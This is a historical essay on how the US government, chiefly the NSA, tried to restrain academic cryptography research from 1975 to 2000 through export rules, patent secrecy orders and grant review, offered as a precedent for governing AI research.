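# State Control of Cryptography Research, 1975–2000, as a Precedent for AI

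## How cryptography became an open research field

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep messages secret or prove who sent them, and cryptanalysis is the breaking of those methods. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work in both, in secret. Then researchers at American universities and companies began to publish on the subject, and the United States government tried to restrain them for about twenty-five years. It used export law, secrecy orders on patent applications, conditions on research grants, a voluntary review of papers, technical standards and product licenses. By 2000 it had given up most of them. Cryptography was an early case of dual-use research in computing, meaning research whose results serve both civilian purposes and military or criminal ones. AI research is also dual-use, so the dispute over cryptography is a natural source of evidence on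 what happens when a government tries to control such a field.

### Keys and key length

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. The paper that did most to open the field, *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976), defined a cryptographic system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each value of the key K. The sender applies the transformation S_K to the plain message P and sends the result, C = S_K(P). The receiver, who also knows K, reverses the transformation to recover P. Anyone who obtains a cipher machine can study how it works, so cryptographers assume that an opponent knows the general method and rely only on keeping the key secret.

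In a computer, the key is a string of bits, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one, and each added bit doubles the work. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in about two years and three months, and every 128-bit key in some 10^22 years. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which has a 56-bit key, for civilian use in 1977, amid a dispute over whether it had weakened the cipher on purpose.

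Doubling the length of a key squares the number of keys a codebreaker may have to try. The historian Kahn (1979) concluded from this in *Cryptology Goes Public* that codemakers can always stay ahead of codebreakers. That holds when the cipher has no hidden flaw and its users handle their keys properly, but codebreakers rely on cases where one of these conditions fails.

### The NSA's two jobs

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects the U.S. government's secret communications. Boak (1981), a senior official on the protective side, told newer staff in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* that the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Few companies sold cipher machines, most of those companies were in Europe, and little was published openly on the subject.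 Kahn wrote that the only cryptologists outside the agency were a few hundred hobbyists who solved pencil-and-paper puzzles.

The whole profession habitually kept its work secret, because a government that learns that others are reading its messages can change its ciphers. During the Second World War the Allies read large parts of Germany's high-level military traffic, and they hid this from the Germans and from their own public for nearly thirty years after the war.

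As long as cryptographic expertise stayed inside the NSA, the agency's two jobs were compatible, because it could equip American forces with strong machines and leave foreign governments with weaker ones. Once a method is published, anyone can use it. A method good enough to protect an American bank can also protect a foreign ministry, and if the NSA withholds it so that it can keep reading the ministry's messages, the bank can't use it either.

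The conflict even affected what the NSA could tell its own customers. People kept asking whether the agency could break the Data Encryption Standard. Boak wrote that it was not doing so, but would not say whether it could. Opponents would learn an upper limit on the agency's analytic power from a "no" and a lower limit from a "yes", and either would help them judge the security of their own systems.

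Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified, described an argument within the NSA in the early 1970s over whether to help design a civilian cipher. One camp held, as the veteran cryptologist Frank Rowlett had since the war, that securing one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

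### Discovery outside the agency

Computers created civilian demand for cryptography. According to Johnson, Lloyds Bank in London asked IBM in 1971 how to secure transactions from a cash dispenser. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher, Lucifer, that had no immediate use. Computer fraud was also growing, and the Privacy Act of 1974 required federal agencies to protect the personal records on their computers.

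Conventional encryption suited these new customers badly because sender and receiver must share a secret key beforehand. Governments sent keys by courier. A commercial network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs, each needing its own key, so a thousand users would need 499,500 keys. Businesses also often want to talk privately with people they have never dealt with before. Diffie and Hellman, both at Stanford, proposed public-key cryptography, in which each user publishes one key for encrypting and keeps a second key, for decrypting, secret. The two keys are mathematically related, but nobody can feasibly compute the secret key from the public one. Anyone can look up the public key in a directory and send its owner a message that only the owner can read.

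In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had no complete public-key system and wrote that the problem was still largely open. They did have a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. For example, two people openly settle on the numbers 23 and 5. One secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and by the same steps announces 19. The first then raises 19 to the 6th power, the second raises 8 to the 15th, and both divide by 23. Both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19, but to find the key has to work backwards from a remainder to a secret exponent. This is quick with 23, but with a prime number hundreds of digits long it was far beyond any computer of the time.

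Within a year, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented a full public-key system in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The system, known as RSA after their initials, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard. The public key contains the product, and the owner keeps the primes secret. The owner can also transform a message with the secret key, and anyone can check the result with the public key, so the system gives electronic messages something like a signature.

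In August 1977 *Scientific American* described the system, and its inventors offered their technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped, self-addressed envelope. They received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), citing Steven Levy's book *Crypto*. Five years later, Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) put the research field at only a few dozen people and fewer than 100 papers a year.

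University research normally ended in publication. Diffie and Hellman presented parts of their work at a workshop in Massachusetts in June 1975 and at a symposium in Sweden in June 1976, and an engineering journal printed the full paper that November. Government officials did not ordinarily read the work at any of these stages, but the government had funded the research from the start. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, supported the Stanford work, and Johnson notes that the NSF and the Office of Naval Research jointly funded RSA.

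The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had reached their ideas without access to classified material, but its staff still regarded the technique as classified because the agency already knew of it. Three cryptographers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out equivalents of both the Stanford and the MIT methods by about 1974, and their government kept the work secret until 1997. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history center, quotes a memorandum of October 15, 1976 in which Andrew Arenth, of the agency's protective side, assessed the damage and concluded that the technique was no longer secret. Diffie and Hellman had rediscovered it within a few years while working on a commercial problem, and rules that bind only people with clearances could not have stopped them.

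The NSA took time to recognize the value of public-key cryptography. In 1981 Boak was not yet prepared to call it the wave of the future, because the keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, a single garbled character would ruin a message, and an impostor could supply a false public key. The NSA's judgment of which publications mattered was therefore uncertain when it wanted a say over them. The government later adopted RSA's large-prime technique for exchanging keys in its secure telephone, the STU-III.

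### What the NSA feared

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he had worried most that foreign countries would adopt ciphers that the agency would find exceedingly hard to break. Boak gave the same reason for what he called a consensus at the NSA. If first-rate American mathematicians and engineers probed deeply into codebreaking, they would teach the governments whose traffic the agency read, and those governments would improve their defenses. The danger seemed acute in the Third World. One faction at the NSA wanted to leave the researchers alone because it thought any public discussion would draw attention to weak ciphers and lead more nations to buy better machines.

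Published research might also show a government that its current cipher was weak. Kahn answered that such warnings work far less often than the agency thought, and the historical record supports him. In 1941 Japan kept its principal diplomatic cipher despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. The German navy suspected during the war that its own systems had been broken, but did not change them. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency had broken, and several of those countries kept their codes. Kahn granted that more cautious governments do react. His cases also concern governments that had to act on a warning, so they are weaker evidence about a government that can buy a better cipher off the shelf.

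The remaining fear was for America's own codes, which stay in service for decades. Wallerstein reported that in 1982 the NSA was designing equipment meant to stay useful until 2030, while some machines in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. The agency extended the life of old equipment by modifying it in small steps, and faster publication of the state of the art would undercut that practice. Boak (1979), in *COMSEC/SIGINT Relations*, an article in an NSA house journal, wrote that the KL-7 cipher machine was designed in 1948, and that the agency fielded some 25,000 copies from 1954 and did not intend to retire it until 1983. The last message had to stay secure for five to ten years after that. A published method of attack could in principle expose decades of traffic, although Boak thought such a discovery less likely than the education of foreign governments.

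NSA staff disagreed widely about how bad this was. In 1979 the agency mathematician Robert Kibler wrote that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded" as outsiders discovered and spread ideas once known only to insiders. That same year, Boak told colleagues that some of them had overreacted. He said public cryptography would make interception harder and more expensive, but most of his friends on the codebreaking side now believed it would not be the end of the world.

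### Hellman's case for public cryptography

Hellman made the opposite argument in a memorandum to Stanford's lawyer in 1977, after a letter to the engineers' society that published his work had warned that such papers might break the law. He conceded that tight government control of cryptography had been enormously useful in the Second World War, when it let the Allies improve their own systems while denying the same improvements to the enemy. But a commercial need for encryption had emerged since the 1940s, because businesses and agencies were moving their records and payments onto computers. This exposed them to theft and, as a more remote possibility, to the kind of surveillance a police state would want. Hellman concluded that inadequate commercial cryptography "poses an internal national security threat."

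Hellman saw security interests on both sides of a dispute usually framed as liberty against security. Wallerstein argued similarly for the National Academy of Sciences that excessive secrecy about cryptography could harm national security, because foreign agents might cause economic chaos by manipulating data in American computers, and strong encryption in business would be one defense. Kahn cited news reports that the Soviet Union was monitoring 100,000 telephone calls a year in the Washington area and had used intercepted conversations of American grain dealers to its advantage in a large grain purchase. In February 1979 the White House directed officials to identify private information that an adversary could use and to encourage companies to protect it.

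Much therefore depended on forecasts of demand for encryption. Inman recalled that when he took office, governments were the main buyers and drug dealers the only others, so he could not see why young academics cared about it. He went to California to ask, and the researchers told him that the new commercial uses of computing would need cryptography that the government was not going to provide. The early market did not support their prediction. In 1981, Boak saw no rush to buy, although a government-endorsed cipher had been on sale for several years. Hellman was asking the country to accept an immediate loss of intelligence for the sake of an economy that did not yet exist.

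### Main events, 1975–2000

- 1975: A researcher asks the NSF whether only the NSA may fund cryptography, and the NSF's lawyers find no basis for the idea.
- November 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish "New Directions in Cryptography".
- July 1977: The Data Encryption Standard takes effect, and an NSA employee warns the engineers' society IEEE that cryptography papers may violate arms export rules.
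- August 1977: *Scientific American* describes RSA.
- October 1977: Hellman presents his group's work at a symposium at Cornell, and the government takes no action.
- 1978: The Patent Office lifts secrecy orders on two encryption inventions after public protest.
- 1980: The American Council on Education forms the Public Cryptography Study Group.
- 1981: The Study Group recommends that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication.
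- 1989: John Gilmore circulates a cryptography paper over the Usenet computer network, an act reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*.
- 1991: Philip Zimmermann releases PGP, a free encryption program.
- 1993: The Clinton administration announces the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a copy of each key held for government access.
- 1995: Daniel Bernstein sues the government over its licensing rules for encryption code.
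- 1996: President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the arms export list to the Commerce Department's controls.
- 1997: GCHQ discloses its earlier invention of public-key methods.
- 1999: A federal appeals panel rules for Bernstein.
- 2000: The Commerce Department lifts most license requirements on exports of commercial encryption.

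## Export law and secrecy orders used against researchers

No statute gave the NSA authority over what people outside the government published, but the government could restrict them indirectly through two laws. One controlled arms exports, and the other let the government keep a patent application secret. In 1977 and 1978, cryptographers received warnings or orders under both.

### How a paper could count as an arms export

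The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 authorized the president to control exports of military goods and services. The State Department carried out the act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which included a Munitions List of items that required an export license. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) concluded from the definitions that they covered academic papers on cryptography.

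The U.S. Munitions List named cryptographic devices and speech scramblers alongside missiles and military trucks. It also covered "technical data", which meant any unclassified information that someone could use, or adapt for use, in designing, making, operating or repairing a listed item. An encryption method fit this definition because someone could use it to build an encryption device. A federal appeals court remarked in 1978 that the basic principles of the diesel engine would fit it too, because they are useful for making army trucks.

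The definition of "export" was just as broad. It covered mailing technical data abroad and disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States, in speech or in writing. The regulations specifically mentioned symposia. On a literal reading, a professor in New York who explained a new cipher to an audience that included one Canadian had exported arms technology. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $100,000 and up to two years in prison.

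ITAR exempted information that was already on sale in bookstores or free to read in public libraries. The exemption did not cover work that had not yet been published, and a footnote made the person who wanted to publish responsible for getting government approval. If the State Department refused a license, the applicant could ask it to reconsider, but the department never had to go before a judge.

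### The Meyer letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977, on Inman's first day as director of the NSA, Joseph A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that it was publishing and exporting articles on encryption, a field that ITAR covered. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues in which Hellman's articles had appeared. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the letter raised the possibility of prosecution under the laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Hellman's group was due to present new work that October at an IEEE symposium on information theory at Cornell University.

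Meyer wrote as a member of the IEEE and gave only his home address. Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, reporters for the journal *Science*, found out that he worked for the NSA, which made the letter look like an official threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded in April 1978 that Meyer had acted on his own, without prompting from any NSA official. The committee published only a four-page summary of a classified study, so outsiders could not check its evidence, but nobody has produced evidence against the finding. The committee also found no government harassment of scientists, though it said that the vagueness of the regulations was itself bad for scholarship.

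Inman cited the Senate's finding in a public speech in January 1979 and called the charge of suppressing scholarship baseless. He conceded that one could read ITAR as requiring government review of scholarly papers before publication, and said the NSA had taken the lead in getting the State Department to clarify the rules.

Before the letter arrived, Hellman had asked NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, and they would not tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether his group could go on publishing. Schwartz found that neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act applied to unclassified work on cryptography. The Arms Export Control Act, read broadly, could count a talk as an export, but it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz concluded that publication was legal, while noting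 that at least one contrary view existed. Hellman recalled Schwartz telling him informally that Stanford would defend him in court, but could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him if he lost.

This opinion came three days before the symposium. Two of the papers were by Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, who would normally have presented them, but Schwartz advised against it. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university might have trouble justifying their legal bills, and a long court case would do more damage to a new PhD than to a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10, 1977, Hellman gave the talks while the two students stood beside him on stage. The government did not prosecute anyone.

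### How a secrecy order works

In 1917, Congress first allowed the Patent Office to suppress inventions, but only in wartime. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power to peacetime. A House subcommittee examined the system in 1980, and the House Committee on Government Operations described it in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

Patent examiners with security clearances checked every application against lists of sensitive fields supplied by the defense agencies. If the Commissioner of Patents thought that disclosure might harm national security, he showed the application to the agencies concerned. If the head of an agency then advised that it would, the Commissioner had to issue a secrecy order, though he could point out that the invention was already in print. In fiscal year 1979 the patent office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to the agencies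 and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried security markings, mostly from the government or its contractors, and 43 covered applications that had arrived without markings.

An inventor under a secrecy order could not publish the invention, describe it to others or apply for a patent abroad without permission. The penalty was up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and possible loss of the application. Dropping the application did not lift the order, because the Patent Office held that the order applied to the subject matter. Each order was supposed to lapse after a year unless the agency renewed it. But orders issued during a national emergency lasted as long as the emergency did, and the emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept them in force without review until March 1979.

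A secrecy order gave no reasons, and until April 1980 the form did not identify the agency that had requested it. An inventor could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but only after petitioning the Patent Office and losing. Three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for violating one. The Invention Secrecy Act also promised compensation, and inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested.

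### The orders against Davida and the Seattle inventors

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation supported his work. In October 1977 the university's patent foundation filed an application for the device. The NSA requested a secrecy order, which reached the patent foundation, Davida and a graduate student of his on April 21, 1978. They could discuss the device only with agents of the federal government.

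Davida could hardly have complied. He first heard of the order by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. His department may already have mailed his technical report to anyone who asked the secretary for it, and some of the material was in a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people who had received the report, which would have involved his colleagues. He also worried that he might have to prove he had not leaked the report. Werner Baum, the chancellor of the campus, wrote at once to the head of the National Science Foundation. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* then broke the story, and the *New York Times* picked it up. On June 15, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph document rescinding it.

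Inman called this order a bureaucratic error. A middle manager at the NSA had made the decision, the agency had no procedure for challenging it, and the material turned out to be in the open literature already. But Inman thought the complaint about academic freedom was unfair. He argued that an inventor who seeks a patent intends to share the idea only for profit, and that there would have been no order if Davida had published in a journal. Davida answered that most of any profit would have gone to the university, which used such income to pay for research. Inman's defense also shows an oddity in the Act, which could silence a researcher for seeking a patent on a method but not for publishing it where every foreign government could read it.

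Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against three inventors in Seattle, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller. They had designed a cheap scrambler for radio and telephone conversations and planned to sell it. Nicolai went to the press and accused the agency of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, 1978, and the inventors received their patent in February 1980.

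Inman took responsibility for the Seattle order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and he believed the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. He said the review followed a new procedure he had set up after the publicity about Davida. But the Seattle order went out at about the same time as Davida's, so he may have been describing a decision to keep it in force. He also told the subcommittee that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicist on the same day, and that an NSA attempt to ban a scrambler was an excellent advertisement for it.

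The NSA then began requiring a board of senior employees to agree before it requested a secrecy order. In one year it gave up 62 old orders, and by 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

In 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office again used the Act against academic cryptographers. It imposed a secrecy order on the Fiat–Shamir identification scheme, which lets a person prove who they are without revealing the secret that proves it. The inventors worked in Israel and had already lectured on the scheme in several countries, and the government soon withdrew the order.

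### The government's own legal doubts

In May 1978, while Davida was still under his order, the Justice Department concluded that the export rules (ITAR) were partly unconstitutional. John Harmon of its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent the opinion to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. American courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a ban or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, violates the First Amendment. Harmon found that ITAR imposed such a restraint on ideas that private scientists had developed on their own. He added that a requirement to submit cryptography papers for review might be lawful if it came with procedural safeguards and precise guidelines.

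Pierce explained that ITAR lacked a safeguard the Supreme Court had required in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Court held that a licensing office must either grant a license promptly or go to court, where the government has to prove that the law does not protect the speech. Under ITAR the government could stop a paper without going to court. Pierce also doubted that Congress had authorized the rule at all, because the 1954 law on which the State Department first based ITAR had mentioned technical data and the 1976 law that replaced it did not.

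One court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), favored the government. Edler had sent missile technology to a French firm without a license. A federal appeals court upheld ITAR but read it narrowly, as covering only data directly and significantly related to a specific item on the Munitions List, and only when the exporter knew or should have known of the prohibited use. Inman took the ruling as support for his view that ITAR was sound, but the Office of Legal Counsel thought a decision about blueprints for military equipment did not settle the question for cryptographic ideas.

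Press treated the opinion as confidential advice, so for nearly two years, researchers who worried about prosecution under ITAR did not know that the government's own constitutional lawyers agreed with them. The House subcommittee made the opinion public in February 1980 by putting it on the record. The next month, Inman testified that the general counsels of both the NSA and the Defense Department rejected the opinion, and that it did not bind his agency. He said that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken, and that he thought both sides had done so here.

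The State Department issued its promised clarification that February. Basic mathematics was exempt, but algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application" were not. Authors could publish in the United States without approval, even though foreigners could buy the published papers, but they needed approval before disclosing cryptologic technical data to foreigners at a professional meeting.

The House Committee on Government Operations said this statement seemed to clarify little. In its December 1980 report, the committee found no law, policy or regulation supporting the NSA's claims over research in public cryptography, and called the export rules "a vague but constant threat" to the field. It praised the NSA for giving up old secrecy orders, but did not accept a mistake by middle management as an excuse for the order against Davida, because the Act makes the head of the agency responsible.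 It recommended that the State Department rewrite ITAR to meet the constitutional objections. The report had no legal force, however, and Pierce was still criticizing the same definitions in 1984.

Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) reached a similar view in an economic study for the Commerce Department, *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*. They advised the government not to use ITAR against scientific talks and papers. They recommended allowing a secrecy order only where the government had shown that the danger of disclosure exceeded its benefits, and wanted officials to help the inventor revise the patent application to avoid an order. They could not say how much intelligence the country would lose, because their project was unclassified and examined only civilian cryptography.

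### Inman's bill

Inman thought the government had too little power over cryptography. In his 1979 speech he said he knew of no limits on publishing such work within the United States, which contradicted Meyer's reading of ITAR. The Invention Secrecy Act did not help him either, because it covered only people who applied for patents. An internal NSA panel had told him he could do nothing, seek legislation, or rely on voluntary cooperation, and he tried legislation first.

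His model was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about atomic energy secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never received government money or seen a classified document. The version for cryptography that Inman outlined in his speech was milder. It would cover only a central core of critical information. The government would carry the burden of proof and would need approval from a court, perhaps a special one that could hear secret evidence. Anyone who lost money because of a restriction would receive full and prompt compensation.

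These safeguards answered several of the objections to ITAR, but the definition of the core was a problem. The NSA's proposal covered publications "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", a category Pierce expected to include a great deal. Publishing such material without a license would have been a crime. Corrigan-Gibbs reported that Hellman also saw a practical problem, because researchers describe their results in talks long before they submit a paper, and a review of manuscripts would come too late.

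According to the NSA's internal history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the president wanted to loosen the Pentagon's hold on anything touching individual rights or academic freedom. The government was also having trouble enforcing the Atomic Energy Act itself. In 1979 it used the act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article about the design of atomic weapons. Another source published the information while the case was on appeal, and the government asked the court to lift the order. Inman turned to the panel's remaining option and asked for the talks with universities that led to voluntary review.

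### Why coercion failed

Weak legal authority was one reason the government did not prosecute Hellman. To convict him, a prosecutor would have had to persuade a court to accept a reading of ITAR that the Justice Department's experts considered unconstitutional. If the government had lost, it could no longer have used that reading to threaten other researchers. Left untested, the rule could still frighten people, as it did the families of two graduate students, but it could not deter researchers who were willing to challenge it.

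The timing was probably more important. Hellman's main results were in print before Meyer wrote his letter, and Davida's report was in circulation before the NSA read his patent application. A secrecy order could not recover copies that a university had already handed out. By contrast, the NSA in 1980 still kept secret six inventions from the 1930s. Four were the work of William Friedman, the government's leading cryptologist, two of them jointly with Frank Rowlett. They came from people doing secret work, whose employer could control the ideas from the start. The government had not even allowed a patent application for two other Friedman inventions.

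Publicity then made the orders hard to maintain. Davida's lasted eight weeks and the Seattle order about six months, though others had lasted for decades. Most secrecy orders applied to contractors who depended on the government for business and had no reason to complain, whereas a professor backed by his chancellor or an inventor with a product to sell had good reason to go to the press.

The laws were sometimes effective. In August 1982 the State, Commerce and Defense Departments used the threat of ITAR penalties to force more than a hundred unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Hellman could ignore a similar threat partly because Stanford had promised to defend him.

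Some cryptographers also withheld their work after private requests from the NSA. Cipher Deavours, an editor of the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee about three papers that went unpublished because of the agency. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted article on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, apparently after a visit from the NSA. Scientists at Sandia Labs dropped a paper on prime numbers after pressure on their superiors. The third paper was Deavours's own, on how Polish mathematicians had broken the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply in about two weeks. About three months later, an official called and asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold the paper back but said he would have liked a decent reason.

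## Grant conditions and voluntary review by the NSA

The National Science Foundation funded much of the cryptographic research outside the government, and a funding agency can reject a proposal without raising the constitutional problems that ITAR did. In 1977 the NSA arranged to see the foundation's proposals on cryptography. After his bill failed, Inman also pursued voluntary review of papers, a distant forerunner of the NSA-led review of AI models in June 2026.

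### How proposals came to the NSA

In June 1975 a National Science Foundation grantee who also worked with the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an official in the foundation's computer research division, that only the NSA could lawfully fund cryptography. Weingarten stopped making new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they answered that they could find no such law and that the NSA's legal office knew of none. The memoranda quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations show that the grantee made the claim, but not whether anyone at the NSA was behind it. They therefore don't fully support Pierce's account of the episode as an attempt by the NSA to end all the foundation's cryptography grants.

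Two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten on April 20, 1977. They suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. Weingarten replied that his lawyers had found no directive that applied to research, and the officials dropped the subject, remarking offhand that they would have to get a law passed. They also asked to "coordinate" with the foundation, without making clear what they meant. Weingarten agreed to send them proposals on cryptography for review, but he would not refuse a grant for reasons the NSA kept secret.

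In a note for the files, Weingarten wrote that he thought the NSA was worried about its secrets but also wanted to keep control of a field that banks, the mail and cable television would soon need. Other parts of the government consulted the NSA on computer security because it had the experts, but nobody had decided to put it in charge. Weingarten thought that decision belonged to people far above him. He wanted all dealings between the two agencies to be formal, with no private understandings about particular projects.

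The NSA and the foundation soon disagreed about what the foundation had agreed to do. In May, Corry thanked the foundation for its willingness to help consider "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who ran the foundation's division of mathematical and computer sciences, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. He expected the NSA's staff to keep up with the research and comment on its technical quality. In November he wrote to Corry that the foundation would file any comment from the NSA as an ordinary review, and that it gave applicants unsigned copies of their reviews on request. The NSA therefore could not use a review to raise an objection it wanted to hide from the applicant. By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the foundation's other divisions informally followed the same practice.

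The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in April 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants. Inman repeated this in his January 1979 speech and said that the NSA commented only on technical merit. But the agency's internal history, as Corrigan-Gibbs reported, describes a missed opportunity. The NSA had reviewed and approved Ronald Rivest's application for the grant that later paid for work on RSA, because its wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest and his colleagues had RSA by April 1977, so the NSA must have read the application before Corry and Boak's visit. Some of the agency's reviewers, or at least its historian, thought the purpose of reading proposals was to find threats. That is hard to do because a proposal for basic research describes a direction, and Rivest himself probably did not know that his would lead to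 a new cipher.

### An offer to take over the funding

The idea that the NSA should pay for academic cryptography came from the foundation. In September 1978 its director, Richard Atkinson, wrote to Inman about what to do if basic research began to touch on sensitive subjects. He suggested that the NSA set up a small program of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2–3 million. The foundation often cut its own spending on a subject once an agency with a practical use for the research was funding it, so the sensitive work would tend to move to the NSA. Inman called the proposal "most attractive" and said it would let the NSA manage the basic research. Atkinson wrote again in December to ask about the preparations, but the planned meetings never took place.

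In testimony to the House subcommittee in March 1980, Inman gave another reason for the NSA's interest. He said that outsiders had so far published only ideas that the government or its collaborators had already examined, usually some years earlier. The foundation might therefore be paying for work that the government had already done, and the NSA could not point this out without revealing the secret work. He added that his staff worried less about current publications than about what the same bright people might produce in ten years.

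### The Adleman and Rivest grants

Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, applied to the foundation to renew his grant. On August 14, 1980, Bruce Barnes of the foundation telephoned to say that it would not pay for parts of the proposal. According to Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the foundation would support his work on the difficulty of problems about whole numbers and on chip design, but not his work on cryptography. Barnes said only that it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and offered to fund the research from the NSA's budget.

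Adleman declined. He had applied to a civilian agency and did not know what terms the NSA would set. If he refused to let it classify his results, it might cut off his funding, and he would have no procedure for contesting that. Rivest, who also had an application before the foundation, was alarmed that the NSA regarded Adleman's research as its concern at all, because the research dealt with what makes a computation easy or hard, a basic question in computer science. If that counted as cryptography, much of the rest of the field might too.

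Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA was ready to begin its own grants and that these two proposals looked like good ones to start with. But he gave the foundation a different reason in letters that July and August. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had judged that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security. Inman may have meant both, but the letters make Adleman's caution look reasonable, because the NSA was offering to fund his work while expecting its publication to do damage.

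The foundation could not ignore Inman's letters, because it had no power to classify information itself. An executive order by President Carter required agencies in that position to refer anything from their employees or contractors that seemed to need classification to an agency that could classify it. In November 1980 Donald Langenberg, the foundation's acting director, set out its policy in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. The foundation would keep funding cryptography, coordinate its grants with the NSA and encourage the NSA to start its own program. It would also make sure that researchers reported whatever it needed to know to carry out Carter's order.

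The foundation approved Adleman's grant on December 9, 1980, with a new clause. He had to notify the foundation immediately of any result that might require classification. Before publishing or circulating it, he had to give the foundation a chance to review it and wait up to sixty days after the foundation received the material for the government to decide. If the government classified the result, Adleman had to help it secure all his notes and papers on the subject. The foundation added that it expected this to happen only in very rare cases.

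The deadline protected Adleman from an agency that failed to answer. But the clause left the initial decision about what to report to a researcher who had no security clearance and no list of sensitive topics. Hellman had asked the NSA for that kind of guidance in the 1970s and received none. Grantees might therefore report almost everything or nothing, depending on how confident they were.

Rivest's employer, MIT, rejected the clause because it conflicted with the institute's policy on cryptographic research. MIT also considered the clause unnecessary, since it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. This practice let the NSA see results early but gave it no power to delay publication. MIT and the foundation negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.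 In April 1982, an executive order by President Reagan required grantees of agencies without classification powers to protect any information the grantees believed should be classified.

The White House settled the dispute over who should fund cryptography research by deciding that both the NSA and the National Science Foundation would, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA made its first unclassified award in fiscal year 1982, and Landau counted four soon afterward. She also found that the foundation was receiving 10 percent more cryptography proposals, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This does not suggest that research was declining, though she thought it was too early to tell.

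The foundation funded both Adleman and Rivest, although the NSA had objected to their proposals. This contradicts Pierce's claim that the NSA had acquired control of the foundation's cryptography funding. The NSA did have influence elsewhere. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency's internal history records that Inman obtained a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. In July 1981, a panel of the foundation's advisers warned that the foundation's tight budget might soon let the NSA dominate the field, and recommended that the Commerce Department also pay for research. It is hard to know how much research the NSA prevented through its influence on funding, because funding agencies often give no reason for refusing a proposal. Some researchers may also have avoided the subject. Pierce cited one scientist who turned down a foundation grant because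 he feared that the NSA would control his work.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The Public Cryptography Study Group was already discussing what to do about publication when the quarrel over Adleman's grant became public. The American Council on Education, which represents universities and colleges, had called a meeting in May 1979 in response to Davida's secrecy order and Inman's request for a dialogue. Participants recommended creating the Study Group, which the National Science Foundation paid for and which first met in Washington on March 31, 1980.

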